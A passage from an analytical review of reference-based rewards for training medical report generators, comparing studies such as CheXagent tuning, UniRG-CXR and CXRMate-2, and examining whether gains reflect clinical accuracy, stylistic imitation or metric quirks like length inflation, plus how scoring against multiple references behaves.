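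The loss in accuracy may also be small. The 2026 paper *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* found that adding BLEU-2 to a clinical reward from the start raised BLEU-4 from 0.046 to 0.081 and lowered the clinical F1 score only from 0.514 to 0.510.

The objection holds if the styles are clinically equivalent and the one the model learns suits the readers. Nothing is lost if a model always writes "no pleural effusion" and never "the pleural spaces are clear". But the reward doesn't measure how easy a style is to read. If most of the training reports are long lists in which an abnormality is easy to overlook, the model will probably write long lists too. A hospital that wants a uniform style would do better to choose one and rewrite the references in it before training.

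The objection doesn't hold if the reports differ in medical content. Suppose that 60% of radiologists think a shadow is pneumonia and 40% think it is partly collapsed lung, with the same similarities as before. The starting model reflects this disagreement, so collapsed lung appears in about four of every ten reports it generates for that X-ray. After DPO, it appears in about one in 90. The model's output now suggests near certainty, although the radiologists disagree as much as before. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise note that diverse outputs can reflect uncertainty between competing hypotheses.

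A blend is sometimes the better report in such a case. "Shadow in the right lower lung, either pneumonia or partial collapse" shares content with both kinds of reference and shows the doctor that the diagnosis is uncertain. But if some radiologists recommend a follow-up scan in three months and others in twelve, a report that gives both intervals also shares content with both kinds of reference, and the doctor can't tell from it when to order the scan.

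## What happened when models were trained on reference-based rewards

Training a model on a metric's score should raise that score, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the model reads X-rays better. The model may report more abnormalities correctly, or it may have learned to write more like the radiologists who wrote the references, including which findings they usually mention. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) concluded that reinforcement learning "effectively enhances specific metrics", but that large models still needed to be more medically correct.

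Some papers report no results that could distinguish between the two explanations. In *RL-ACRGNet* (2026), adding reinforcement learning raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, from 0.089 to 0.121 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.114 to 0.287 on IU X-ray. The other metrics in that comparison also measure word overlap. Studies that include metrics that weren't used as rewards, reports from another hospital or radiologists' assessments are more informative.

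### A metric in place of a radiologist

In 2024, Hein and colleagues tuned two models on cases from MIMIC-CXR, using preference pairs chosen using GREEN or BERTScore. They tuned CheXagent on 80,000 cases and its smaller successor, CheXagent-2, on about 148,000. They tried five tuning methods on CheXagent, and the most successful was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single reports labelled good or bad. They used only DPO on CheXagent-2.

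The table gives results on the MIMIC-CXR test set. The last column is the average of four CheXbert-F1 scores, in per cent.

| Model | Metric that chose the reports | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, untuned | – | 0.249 | 0.856 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent with KTO | GREEN | 0.328 | 0.867 | 51.7 |
| CheXagent with KTO | BERTScore | 0.304 | 0.872 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent-2, untuned | – | 0.326 | 0.888 | 55.1 |
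| CheXagent-2 with DPO | GREEN | 0.387 | 0.891 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 with DPO | BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.896 | 55.0 |

Each metric rose most when it was used to choose the training reports. But the other metrics usually rose too, and for CheXagent, training on reports chosen with BERTScore raised CheXbert-F1 more than training on those chosen with GREEN. Since CheXbert-F1 compares labels rather than text, a change of wording should have little effect on it. A general-purpose metric like BERTScore may have helped because the training pairs differed in diagnosis as well as phrasing, at least as measured against the one reference. On one version of CheXbert-F1, the reports chosen with BERTScore scored 0.680 and the rejected ones scored 0.488.

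CheXagent-2 was better to begin with and improved less. Only one of its four CheXbert-F1 scores changed significantly, rising from 57.8 to 59.7 whichever metric was used for training, and Hein and colleagues used a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

Part of CheXagent's larger gain may come from how it generated its test reports. CheXagent drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities, while CheXagent-2 always took the most probable word. Tuning tends to concentrate probability on typical reports, so random drawing then produces fewer odd ones. This could have raised CheXagent's score even if it recognised nothing new on the X-rays, but it could not have helped CheXagent-2. Scoring the untuned CheXagent on reports built from its most probable words would show how much this matters.

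### Reports that grew to twice their length

Hein and colleagues tried several settings for each tuning method, such as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and kept those that scored best on a separate set of MIMIC-CXR cases. When they chose settings by GREEN score, four of the five methods made CheXagent's reports substantially longer. The reference reports averaged 58.4 words.

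| Tuning method | Average words, settings chosen by GREEN | Average words, settings chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

Most of the extra text repeated what the report had already said, word for word or in paraphrase. GREEN has no term for length, and its formula may reward repetition. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the report states two of those matched findings twice, and GREEN's language model counts them again, the score rises to 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86.

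The preferred reports in the training pairs were only 7% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 56.3 words against 52.7. But tuning on pairs can magnify a small, consistent difference, and Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO did this to a slight bias towards longer text. Even LC-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, doubled the reports' length at the weakest penalty they tried.

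Their remedy was a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN ÷ max(words in the output ÷ words in the reference, 1)

LC-GREEN halves the score of a report twice as long as its reference, but takes nothing off a report that is no longer than its reference. It was used only to choose among the settings, because marking new pairs and tuning the models again would have taken too much computing power. Choosing the settings this way still cut DPO's reports from 140 words to 69.

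But LC-GREEN also makes the score depend more on the habits of the reference's author. In the earlier example of a normal X-ray, the score of the model's error-free 13-word report would fall from 1 to 0.77 against the ten-word list, and to at most 0.31 against the four-word summary. Used as a reward, LC-GREEN would train a model to be as brief as the radiologists who wrote the training reports.

CheXagent-2 is a less clear case. Its reports grew from 46.8 words to 60.9 with settings chosen by GREEN and to 54.7 with LC-GREEN, which brought them closer to the length of the references. Hein and colleagues think the tuning may have closed a gap with the references rather than exploited the metric. The average length doesn't show whether the added words described abnormalities that the shorter reports had missed or the normal findings that Boston radiologists like to list.

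### A reward built from several metrics

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They first trained their model, UniRG-CXR, to reproduce reports from four collections, then trained it on the two-stage reward described earlier. The first reward stage used three similarity metrics and no KL penalty. The second added CheXprompt's error count and a small KL penalty, partly to stop the model from over-optimising for the LLM judge.

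On the ReXrank leaderboard of February 2026, UniRG-CXR had the best 1/RadCliQ score on all four collections, more than 50% above the previous best on two of them. The first stage of training targeted RadCliQ directly, so this is the least surprising result. UniRG-CXR also beat earlier models on RaTEScore, which wasn't in the reward, but RaTEScore uses the same reference, so it isn't an independent check.

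Liu and colleagues also trained a version without CheXprompt in the reward and counted its errors on 1,024 MIMIC-CXR cases during training. The number of errors per report fluctuated without consistent improvement, whereas it fell steadily with CheXprompt in the reward. Similarity on three metrics, two of them designed for radiology, therefore didn't reliably mean fewer errors according to an LLM judge.

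The steady fall in the full version's error count is harder to interpret, because that version was trained to lower that count. In the final evaluation, CheXprompt again counted errors against the references. It found four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma.

Four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India checked reports for CheXpert Plus cases without relying on the references. They saw the current X-ray, any earlier ones and the clinical context, then rated each report from 1 to 5 and recorded its errors.

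| Model | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | Clinically significant false findings | Clinically significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 0.533 | 1.283 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 0.292 | 0.875 |

UniRG-CXR's results are the best evidence so far that a model trained on a reference-based reward can write clinically better reports than its rivals. Its advantage was largest in avoiding false findings. It made only slightly fewer errors in total than GPT-5, a general-purpose model (2.49 versus 2.58).

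The radiologists didn't assess UniRG-CXR as it was before reinforcement learning, though. The four models differ in their underlying language model, training data and training method, and any of these could explain part of the lead. Liu and colleagues compared different rewards from the same starting model, but they judged those versions with metrics.

### CXRMate-2 and the radiologists in Brisbane

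An Australian line of models has used similarity rewards for longer. The first, CXRMate, appeared in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023). *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) used a reward that gave equal weight to BERTScore and to a similarity measure based on CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text. Applying this reward separately to the findings and the impression improved the impression but made almost no difference to the findings.

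Another 2024 version, *CXRMate-RRG24*, used RadGraph as its reward and added a term that kept the model's word probabilities more spread out. Its developers wanted to prevent "overfitting to common phrases" and considered the term essential for the varied reports in their data. They evidently treated the pull towards standard phrasing as a practical problem.

*Toward Clinically Acceptable Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) presents CXRMate-2, a model trained by reinforcement learning on a composite reward for similarity in meaning to radiologists' reports. On MIMIC-CXR, it scored 11.2% higher than MedGemma 1.5 on GREEN and 24.4% higher on RadGraph-XL, a newer relative of RadGraph-F1. These figures compare two different models, so they don't measure what the reward contributed.

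The paper also compares the generated reports with the original reports in a blinded test. For 120 MIMIC-CXR studies, three consultant radiologists saw a generated report and the radiologist's report in random order, and could prefer either one or neither. In 45% of ratings, they preferred the generated report or considered the two equal, and the paper calls both outcomes acceptable. They preferred the radiologist's report mainly because it included more of the findings, and they often preferred the generated report for its readability.

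If both kinds of report were equally good, radiologists would prefer the generated one or call a tie at least half the time, and more often if ties were common. A rate of 45% is therefore further from parity than it may look. The paper finds no significant difference for seven of the eight types of finding it analysed, but with 120 studies divided among eight types, each has only about 15 studies and 45 ratings, so only a large difference would have been significant.

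*Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator* (Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues) appears to describe the same pilot, although it doesn't name the model and gives a rate of 43%. The three raters, who worked at a hospital in Brisbane, all agreed on only 36% of the studies, and their kappa of 0.128 was close to chance. Generated reports did worst on pulmonary congestion, a subtle finding, for which 33% were acceptable.

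The better readability and the missing findings both match what the earlier calculation predicts for a reward that favours typical reports. A reader in Brisbane may like a clear, conventional report even if it follows Boston habits, and still notice what it lacks. But a model also omits findings it can't recognise, and pulmonary congestion is hard to see. Without ratings of CXRMate-2 from before reinforcement learning, there is no way to tell how much the reward contributed to either result.

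### Pairs that differ only in their findings

In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to remove style from the training signal. They criticise the common practice of building preference pairs with the reference as the preferred report and the model's own output as the rejected one. The two texts differ in findings but also in word order, sentence structure and connecting phrases, so training can teach the model to sound like the reference without correcting its mistakes. This should be less of a problem for CheXalign, because one model wrote both reports in each pair.

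The DPO-Clin method first extracts the medical entities from the output and the reference, noting whether each text describes the entity as present or absent. It then matches the entities and sorts them into those that are correct, additional, missing or given the wrong status. GPT-4o uses this list to write a new preferred report with the reference's facts and the output's wording.

Suppose a model writes, "There is no pleural effusion. Heart size is normal", and the reference reads, "Small left effusion. Unremarkable cardiac silhouette." The new report might read, "There is a small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." This differs from the model's report only in the effusion, so training the model to prefer it can't teach it to write "unremarkable cardiac silhouette".

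A second step makes the preference depend on the image. DPO-Clin searches the training data for a similar X-ray whose report agrees with the model's mistaken output, in this case an X-ray without an effusion. For that image, the preference is reversed. A model that merely learned to mention effusions more often would improve on the first image but get worse on the second, so it has to use the difference between the images to improve on both.

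Hu and colleagues tested DPO-Clin on MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and a set of endoscopy reports from their own institution. They report that it significantly improved two starting models on clinical metrics and outperformed other DPO-based methods. This supports their criticism of ordinary pairs. However, the full method has a third component that creates extra pairs from findings the model got right but was unsure of, so the overall lead doesn't show how much matching the style contributed.

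Matching the wording doesn't solve the problem of selection either. If the model correctly reports an old rib fracture that the radiologist left out, DPO-Clin counts it as fabricated. The new preferred report has to follow the reference's facts, so it omits the fracture, and the model still learns to leave it out, though in its own style rather than the radiologist's.

### Scoring answers directly against a reference answer

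*G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on one task outside report generation. The researchers trained models to explain medical reports to patients who had uploaded them and asked a question. A doctor can answer such a question in many acceptable ways, and the researchers argue that a physician's answer shows what a response should cover but is not the only good response.

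One of the rewards came from PROMETHEUS, an LLM judge that compares the whole answer directly with a reference answer. Xie and colleagues found that the model trained on this reward did worse than their own. They say the comparison is too coarse for PROMETHEUS to judge with confidence, which makes the reward unstable. Their own reward checks individual medical claims against the patient's report and medical sources, and uses a checklist for each case. The model trained with DPO did worst, scoring 1.032 overall, below all four untuned models in the study (1.358 to 1.626).

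GPT-5.2 assigned these scores using rules that clinicians had written. In a separate blind test on 250 cases, three clinicians preferred G-CARL's answers to those of a model trained to reproduce the reference answers and those of a model trained on an LLM judge's overall score. The margins included 136 to 85 and 106 to 64. The blind test didn't include PROMETHEUS, so the case against direct scoring rests on GPT-5.2's scores and the researchers' explanation of them. The rewards also differ in several ways at once, including whether the judge can look up medical evidence.

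The researchers also tested the models on CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, without further training. Training to reproduce the doctors' reference answers had lowered the rating for professional quality from 3.58 to 3.48, while G-CARL reached 3.61. The differences are slight, but they suggest that the benefit of copying doctors' answers for one task didn't carry over to the other.

### Better findings or closer imitation

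If training has only taught a model the house style of MIMIC-CXR, its advantage should shrink on reports from another hospital, where radiologists write differently. Hein and colleagues tuned their models on MIMIC-CXR and also tested them on CheXpert Plus, with mixed results. With KTO and pairs chosen by GREEN, CheXagent's GREEN score rose by 37% on CheXpert Plus, compared with 32% on MIMIC-CXR. CheXagent-2's gain fell from 19% on MIMIC-CXR to 11% on CheXpert Plus with GREEN pairs, and from 8% to 3% with BERTScore pairs.

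The shrinking gains fit the idea that CheXagent-2 partly learned local habits. But the CheXpert Plus test sets contained only 208 and 151 cases, and each result comes from a single training run. Length also affected the comparison. CheXagent trained with DPO on GREEN pairs gained 30% on GREEN at both hospitals, but its LC-GREEN gains were 21% on MIMIC-CXR and only 10% on CheXpert Plus.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of UniRG-CXR without any data from IU X-ray or from a private American collection of 11,815 studies, and it still beat earlier models on both. *EditGRPO* (2025), which uses the unweighted sum of several clinical metrics as its reward, also includes tests on collections outside the training data.

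These tests aren't enough to settle the question, because the metric still compares each output with a single report from the second hospital. A model can improve its score there by learning habits that American radiologists share, such as listing the same normal structures in the same order. It can also recognise more abnormalities without improving its score, if the second hospital's reports don't mention them.

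Hein and colleagues trained only CheXagent's language model and left its image encoder, the part that converts the X-ray into numbers, unchanged. The tuned models therefore received the same visual information as before, although they could make better use of it. On six other tasks with chest X-rays, such as identifying a disease or answering a question, CheXagent's average accuracy was 76.0% before tuning and between 75.4% and 76.2% afterwards. CheXagent-2's stayed at 82.2%.

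The researchers took this as a sign that tuning had done no harm. It also suggests that the models had not become much better at recognising disease. With KTO, for instance, CheXagent's accuracy at identifying a single disease rose from 62.8% to 63.2%. The tuning seems to have mainly changed what the models wrote about the things they could already detect.

This kind of imitation can make a report better for the patient, as when a model that could already detect effusions but often left them out starts to mention them. Hein and colleagues asked a radiologist to mark reports on three cases they had selected. In one, CheXagent-2 had described the lungs as clear apart from a shadow at the base of the left lung, and missed small effusions on both sides. After tuning with GREEN, it reported the effusions and no longer called the rest of the lungs clear. The marks led to similar conclusions in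 the other two cases, though some tuned reports were repetitive.

Liu and colleagues tested models on patients with earlier X-rays and found some evidence that a model trained on a reference-based reward uses the image. For comparison, they calculated the score for copying the patient's previous report without looking at the new X-ray. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma barely beat that score. UniRG-CXR beat it clearly, even when the disease had progressed, improved or newly appeared, making the previous report out of date. However, the comparison doesn't show whether UniRG-CXR learned to do this from the reward or from its earlier training.

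To test the reward's effect directly, researchers would train the same starting model with and without it, then apply both versions to X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data. Radiologists would check the reports against the images without knowing which version had written them. No published study appears to have done this. Hein and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, but had one radiologist look at three cases. In the study by Liu and colleagues, four radiologists assessed reports, but none of the reports came from an untuned version of the model.

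The gains are probably partly clinical and partly stylistic. CheXagent's improvement on CheXbert-F1 is hard to explain by wording alone, and radiologists who looked at the X-rays preferred UniRG-CXR to its rivals. But the similarity reward didn't steadily reduce errors without CheXprompt, and CXRMate-2's reports read well but lacked findings. The balance also seems to depend on the metric and the tuning method, since the same GREEN score led to reports of 63 words with ORPO and 140 with DPO.

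Cost is a strong argument for these rewards. Hein and colleagues scored four reports for each of CheXagent's 80,000 training cases, or 320,000 reports. At one minute per report, a radiologist would need more than 5,300 hours to do the same work, and the researchers would have to pay for it again whenever they wanted to train on a new model's outputs. But blind ratings are affordable as a final check. The CXRMate-2 pilot needed 360, and a first comparison of one model with and without the reward could be as small.

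## Whether scoring against several references helps

Most of the rewards described so far compared each output with one expert's text. If a second radiologist would have written a different report, an obvious remedy is to collect that report too. But the metric then has to combine several comparisons into one number, and how it does so affects which outputs score highest.

### Averaging the scores or keeping the highest

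In the invented example, 60% of experts write in style A and 40% in style B. Suppose a case has one reference in each style.

| Output | Score against A | Score against B | Mean scoring | Max scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Blend | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.65 |

Mean scoring ranks the blend first, although no expert writes that way. Max scoring gives A and B the same score and ranks the blend last, because the blend isn't very close to either reference.

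Real references won't always come in balanced sets. If each one comes from a randomly chosen expert, mean scoring gives the same expected scores as a single reference, and extra references only reduce the noise. The standard deviation of A's score on a single case falls from 0.24 with one reference to 0.11 with five.

Less noise is normally an advantage, but not when the scores decide preference pairs. With five references and mean scoring, A beats B whenever at least three references are in style A. That happens 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single reference, so DPO would push the model more strongly towards A.

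Max scoring changes the expected scores themselves:

| References per case | A | B | Blend | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

With two references, the blend no longer scores highest, but A's lead over B starts to shrink only with a third. After reinforcement learning with β = 0.05, the model would write A in 92% of cases with one or two references and in 75% with five. The starting model wrote it in 60%.

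With preference pairs, the result depends a lot on how the developers handle ties. Five references usually include both styles, so A and B both score 0.80. If the developers break these ties at random, A wins 53% of the pairs. If they drop the ties, A wins 88% of the remaining pairs, because five references in the same style are much more likely to be all A than all B.

Max scoring gives a mistaken output full credit if even one reference makes the same mistake. Suppose one radiologist in ten would mistake a fold of skin on an X-ray for the edge of a collapsed lung, and an output scores 1 if any reference agrees with it and 0 otherwise. With one reference, the mistaken output has an expected score of 0.10 and the correct one 0.90. With five, the expected scores are 0.41 and almost 1, so the correct output's lead shrinks from 0.80 to 0.59. The metric can't exclude mistaken references because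 it compares only text, and a mistake looks the same in text as a reasonable minority opinion.

Max scoring also hardly penalises a report for omitting a finding that few radiologists mention. In the earlier GREEN example, where 30% of radiologists would mention a nodule, using five references and max scoring raises the expected score from 0.86 to 0.97 for a report that mentions it, and from 0.94 to almost 1 for one that doesn't. The second score is so high because at least one of the five references almost always omits the nodule too.

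BLEU instead accepts a match from any of the references, so one output can collect matches from several. In the earlier example, one radiologist reported a normal X-ray as a list and another in a one-sentence summary. An output that gives the summary followed by the list has a BLEU-2 score of 0.70 against the list alone, 0.26 against the summary alone and 0.93 against both together. This does little harm when the references are equivalent, but when they disagree, an output can combine half a sentence from each and express neither expert's opinion.

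### Giving better references more weight

*deltaBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) deals with bad references by having people rate each one from −1 to 1. It works like BLEU, except that each matching word sequence is weighted by the rating of the highest-rated reference that contains it. If the best reference is rated 1, a sequence found only in a reference rated 0.5 gets half credit, and one found only in a reference rated −0.5 gets a penalty of the same size. If every reference is rated 1, the result is ordinary BLEU.

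The researchers tested deltaBLEU on replies to Twitter messages. Each message had only one real reply, so they searched 29 million exchanges for replies to similar messages and added 15 of these as candidate references. Five crowd workers rated how well each candidate fitted its new conversation. Some candidates fitted badly, such as "the weather in russia is very cool" in reply to "yeah i can imagine".

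The researchers then checked whether differences in score between two systems, over batches of 100 replies, matched differences in human ratings. With one reference, the correlation was 0.260 for BLEU and 0.280 for deltaBLEU. When they added only the references rated 0.6 or higher, the correlations rose to 0.343 and 0.405. Also adding the lower-rated references reduced BLEU's correlation to 0.318 but raised deltaBLEU's to 0.484. BLEU's drop is well within its confidence interval, but the difference between the two metrics is harder to attribute to chance.

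Weights could reduce the damage from a mistaken medical reference, but an expert would have to rate the references, whereas crowd workers can tell that Russian weather is off topic. The weights could then reflect the expert's own reporting practice. For example, a radiologist may mark down a colleague's report for leaving out a healed fracture.

Yim and colleagues tested deltaBLEU and other metrics on medical answers. Its average correlation with expert ratings was 0.18 to 0.23 on their three English collections, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for three general-purpose LLM judges. They didn't include plain BLEU in the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether deltaBLEU's weights helped. It does suggest that combining references better can't make up for the limits of a metric that only counts matching words.

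### One, two or three doctors' answers

Yim and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges do better with more references. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the same answers to patients' questions about wounds and skin conditions using three, two, one or no reference answers. With no references, the judges had only the question and the patient's photographs to grade against. The table shows the average of three correlation coefficients between the judges' grades and doctors' overall ratings.

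| Questions | Judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care | GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Wound care | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Dermatology | GPT-4o | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| Dermatology | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.138 | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.414 |

On wound care, both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, improved with every added reference. On dermatology, the first reference made a very large difference, but GPT-4o got steadily worse with each one after that, and Gemini did best with two.

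The researchers suggest that the dermatology references are too varied and random, since some questions have several different answers. This is plausible because the original answers came from an online forum, and the researchers added two per question from board-certified dermatologists. The test set has 926 reference answers for 100 questions. If a judge's single reference came from a dermatologist and the extra ones came from the forum, the decline would be due to the quality of the extra references, not their number.

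These differences are not large. The wound-care test covers 279 answers, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. The comparisons are somewhat more precise than that suggests, because the judges graded the same answers each time, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The two judges' results on wound care match, which is some reassurance, but both sets of results rely on the same references and the same doctors' ratings.

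An LLM judge also has to choose how to combine references unless the instructions specify a method. The Chinese instructions gave full marks to a complete answer that was factually consistent with at least one reference, which amounts to max scoring. The English instructions stated only that the references came from experts and could be used in the evaluation.

Two of the paper's sample explanations show the possible effects. In an English case, GPT-4o gave 0 to an answer that suggested parapsoriasis and advised seeing a dermatologist, partly because the references mostly pointed to psoriasis. The judge was in effect following the majority of the references. In a Chinese case, DeepSeek-V3 gave full marks to an answer because it was almost identical to the last reference. Under the Chinese rule, a single reference that mentioned parapsoriasis could have earned the English answer some credit.

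For metrics that compute a similarity score, the researchers tried both mean and max scoring, and neither was consistently better. With BLEURT, a metric trained to imitate human ratings, max scoring did better on English wound care (0.26 against 0.20) and mean scoring did slightly better on Chinese wound care (0.22 against 0.20). With BERTScore, the largest difference was on Chinese dermatology, where max scoring reached 0.39 and mean scoring 0.34. The raters there judged whether an answer was consistent with the references, which may suit max scoring because it uses only the closest reference.

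### When the reference comes from the output

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of metric. Moramarco and colleagues had three kinds of reference note for each consultation: the consulting clinician's own, those the reviewing GPs took while listening to the recording, and the output after a GP had corrected it. They measured how well each metric predicted the time a GP needed to correct a note.

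| Metric | Clinician's note | GP's own note | Corrected output | Average of the three scores | Maximum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0.654 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 | 0.571 | 0.590 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.646 | 0.538 | 0.564 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.098 | 0.642 | 0.557 | 0.565 |

The values are correlations, with the sign reversed where a higher score should mean less editing. Levenshtein distance is the number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It doesn't account for medical meaning or even for words, yet it had the highest correlation for all three kinds of reference.

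Using the corrected output as the reference makes every metric in the table look better than it is, because that reference is a copy of the output with some changes. If the GP changed nothing, the two texts are identical and the distance is 0. Each correction increases both the distance and the editing time, so the metric largely measures the editing it is supposed to predict. Such a reference is also useless for testing new models, since someone has to correct each new output by hand, and by then the editing time is already known.

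The clinician's note has a milder form of the same problem. It was also one of the five notes being tested, so it matched itself perfectly, and the clinicians' notes took less time to correct than the models' (an average of 97 seconds versus 136).

The GPs' own notes are the study's only references that are independent of every text under test, and they gave the worst results. The number of sentences in a note predicted editing time with a correlation of 0.413, and only Levenshtein distance did better when a GP's note was the reference. The results were poor partly because the GPs wrote their notes as reminders, not as records. The researchers also point out that each consultation had only one clinician's note, which allowed them to average the five GPs' editing times and remove some of the noise.

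In 18 of the 24 versions of the metrics, taking the highest score across the three references predicted editing time better than averaging the scores. But one of the references was the corrected output, which will usually be the closest to the original output on a similarity metric, so keeping the highest score often amounts to using that reference alone. A fair test of max scoring would have combined only the clinician's note and the GPs' notes, and the paper doesn't report that combination.

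### How much a single reference can understate

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, measured how models' scores change when other valid answers are allowed. Their benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions that a doctor might ask about a patient's history when admitting them to hospital. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the questions and reference answers from the patients' records, and physicians checked them.

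The scoring splits each answer into separate facts. Fact recall is the share of the reference's facts that the model's answer contains, and fact precision is the share of the model's facts that the reference contains. Differences in wording should therefore matter little, and the remaining differences are mostly in which facts each answer includes. When the physicians checked the original set of 675 answers, they disagreed about completeness for 116 but about relevance for only 32. Cahoon and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disputed answers and found that most disputes came from preferences about the level of detail.

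For 100 of the questions, Gemini produced other reasonable interpretations, which differed in period, focus or detail. A question about a patient's urinary infections could be answered with the latest infection and its treatment, or with a list going back ten years. Gemini then answered each interpretation from the point of view of a randomly chosen professional, such as a pharmacist or an emergency doctor. Four board-certified physicians decided which answers also correctly addressed the original question. They accepted at least one for 87 of the 100 questions, and a little over three on average.

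The researchers rescored the same model outputs against all the accepted answers and kept the highest score. Average fact recall rose by 0.12 and fact precision by 0.14, relative increases of 31% and 45%. The best and worst of the 38 combinations of model and search method kept their ranks, but some in between moved. Kimi K2.6, when given the most recent 180,000 tokens of a patient's notes, rose from tenth to fourth place for recall.

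Cahoon and colleagues conclude that a single reference substantially understates what the models can do, and describe their scoring as the most optimistic scenario. It is optimistic in several ways:

- Max scoring can't lower a score, so some increase was certain. If a model's recall varied between equally good references with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best of four scores would be about 0.12 above their average.
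- The highest recall and the highest precision can come from different references. An output could contain everything in a short reference and be fully covered by a long one, without being a good match for either.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references and was also one of the nine models tested.

The figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on how much a single reference understates scores on these questions. The change in ranking is harder to dismiss, because every system had the same additional references. The models left out relevant facts even when scored against the most favourable reference, so a strict reference explains only part of their low recall.

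### A second expert or a rewriting of the first

Having a person or a language model rewrite one expert's text costs less than collecting a second expert's, but it adds wording without adding a second opinion. Jeong and colleagues showed that a model can rewrite radiology reports with few important changes in meaning. If the radiologist left out a nodule, though, five rewritings leave it out too, and an output that mentions it loses marks against all of them. Close agreement between the scores is not strong evidence, because all the references come from one person's reading of one X-ray.

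Research on translation shows that a second expert's reference has the opposite weakness. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 systems that had translated English news into German. The 1,997 test sentences already had one reference translation. The researchers commissioned a second from professional translators, then had other linguists paraphrase both as much as possible without changing the meaning.

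They used BLEU to rank the 22 systems with different references. They measured how well each ranking agreed with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order as in the human ratings.

| Reference | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
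| Paraphrase of the second | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four texts | 0.75 |

Using both translations was no better than using the second alone, and a single paraphrase did as well as any combination. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, and a rise from 0.72 to 0.79 puts only about eight more of them in the right order, so the range is narrow. Still, none of these results supports the common assumption that more references make BLEU more reliable.

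Freitag and colleagues attribute the result to habits that translators share. Human translations tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, so scoring against a second translation favours the same kind of output as scoring against the first. A thorough paraphrase departs from that order and structure. Adding paraphrases to the ordinary translations has little effect, because the translations already supply most of the matching word sequences. The researchers also propose another way of combining references, which they found more effective than BLEU's for high-quality translations.

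The most accurate reference was not the most useful either. Human raters gave the second translation 86.7 out of 100 for accuracy and the paraphrase of the original 81.8, but the paraphrase produced the better ranking. This finding may not carry over to medicine, where a small loss of accuracy in a reference can mean a missed diagnosis.

Two radiologists at the same hospital are like the two translators. They may disagree about a shadow, and a second report captures that disagreement, but they are likely to share a house style, so scoring against either report favours text written in that style. Rewriting a report changes its style without adding a second opinion. A radiologist from another hospital could supply both a new opinion and new wording, but a low score against that report wouldn't show whether the opinion or the wording was responsible. Covering both kinds of variation would take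 several radiologists' readings, each written up in more than one style.

Rewritings help less with metrics that are little affected by most differences in wording, such as CRIMSON, and there is more reason to add a second reader. For BLEU and RadGraph-F1, a second reader who writes in the same house style may hardly change the ranking.

### Training against five references

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward for training general-purpose chatbots, and one of their experiments used several references. They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people who had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. The 889 questions had no reference answers, so nine language models wrote some.

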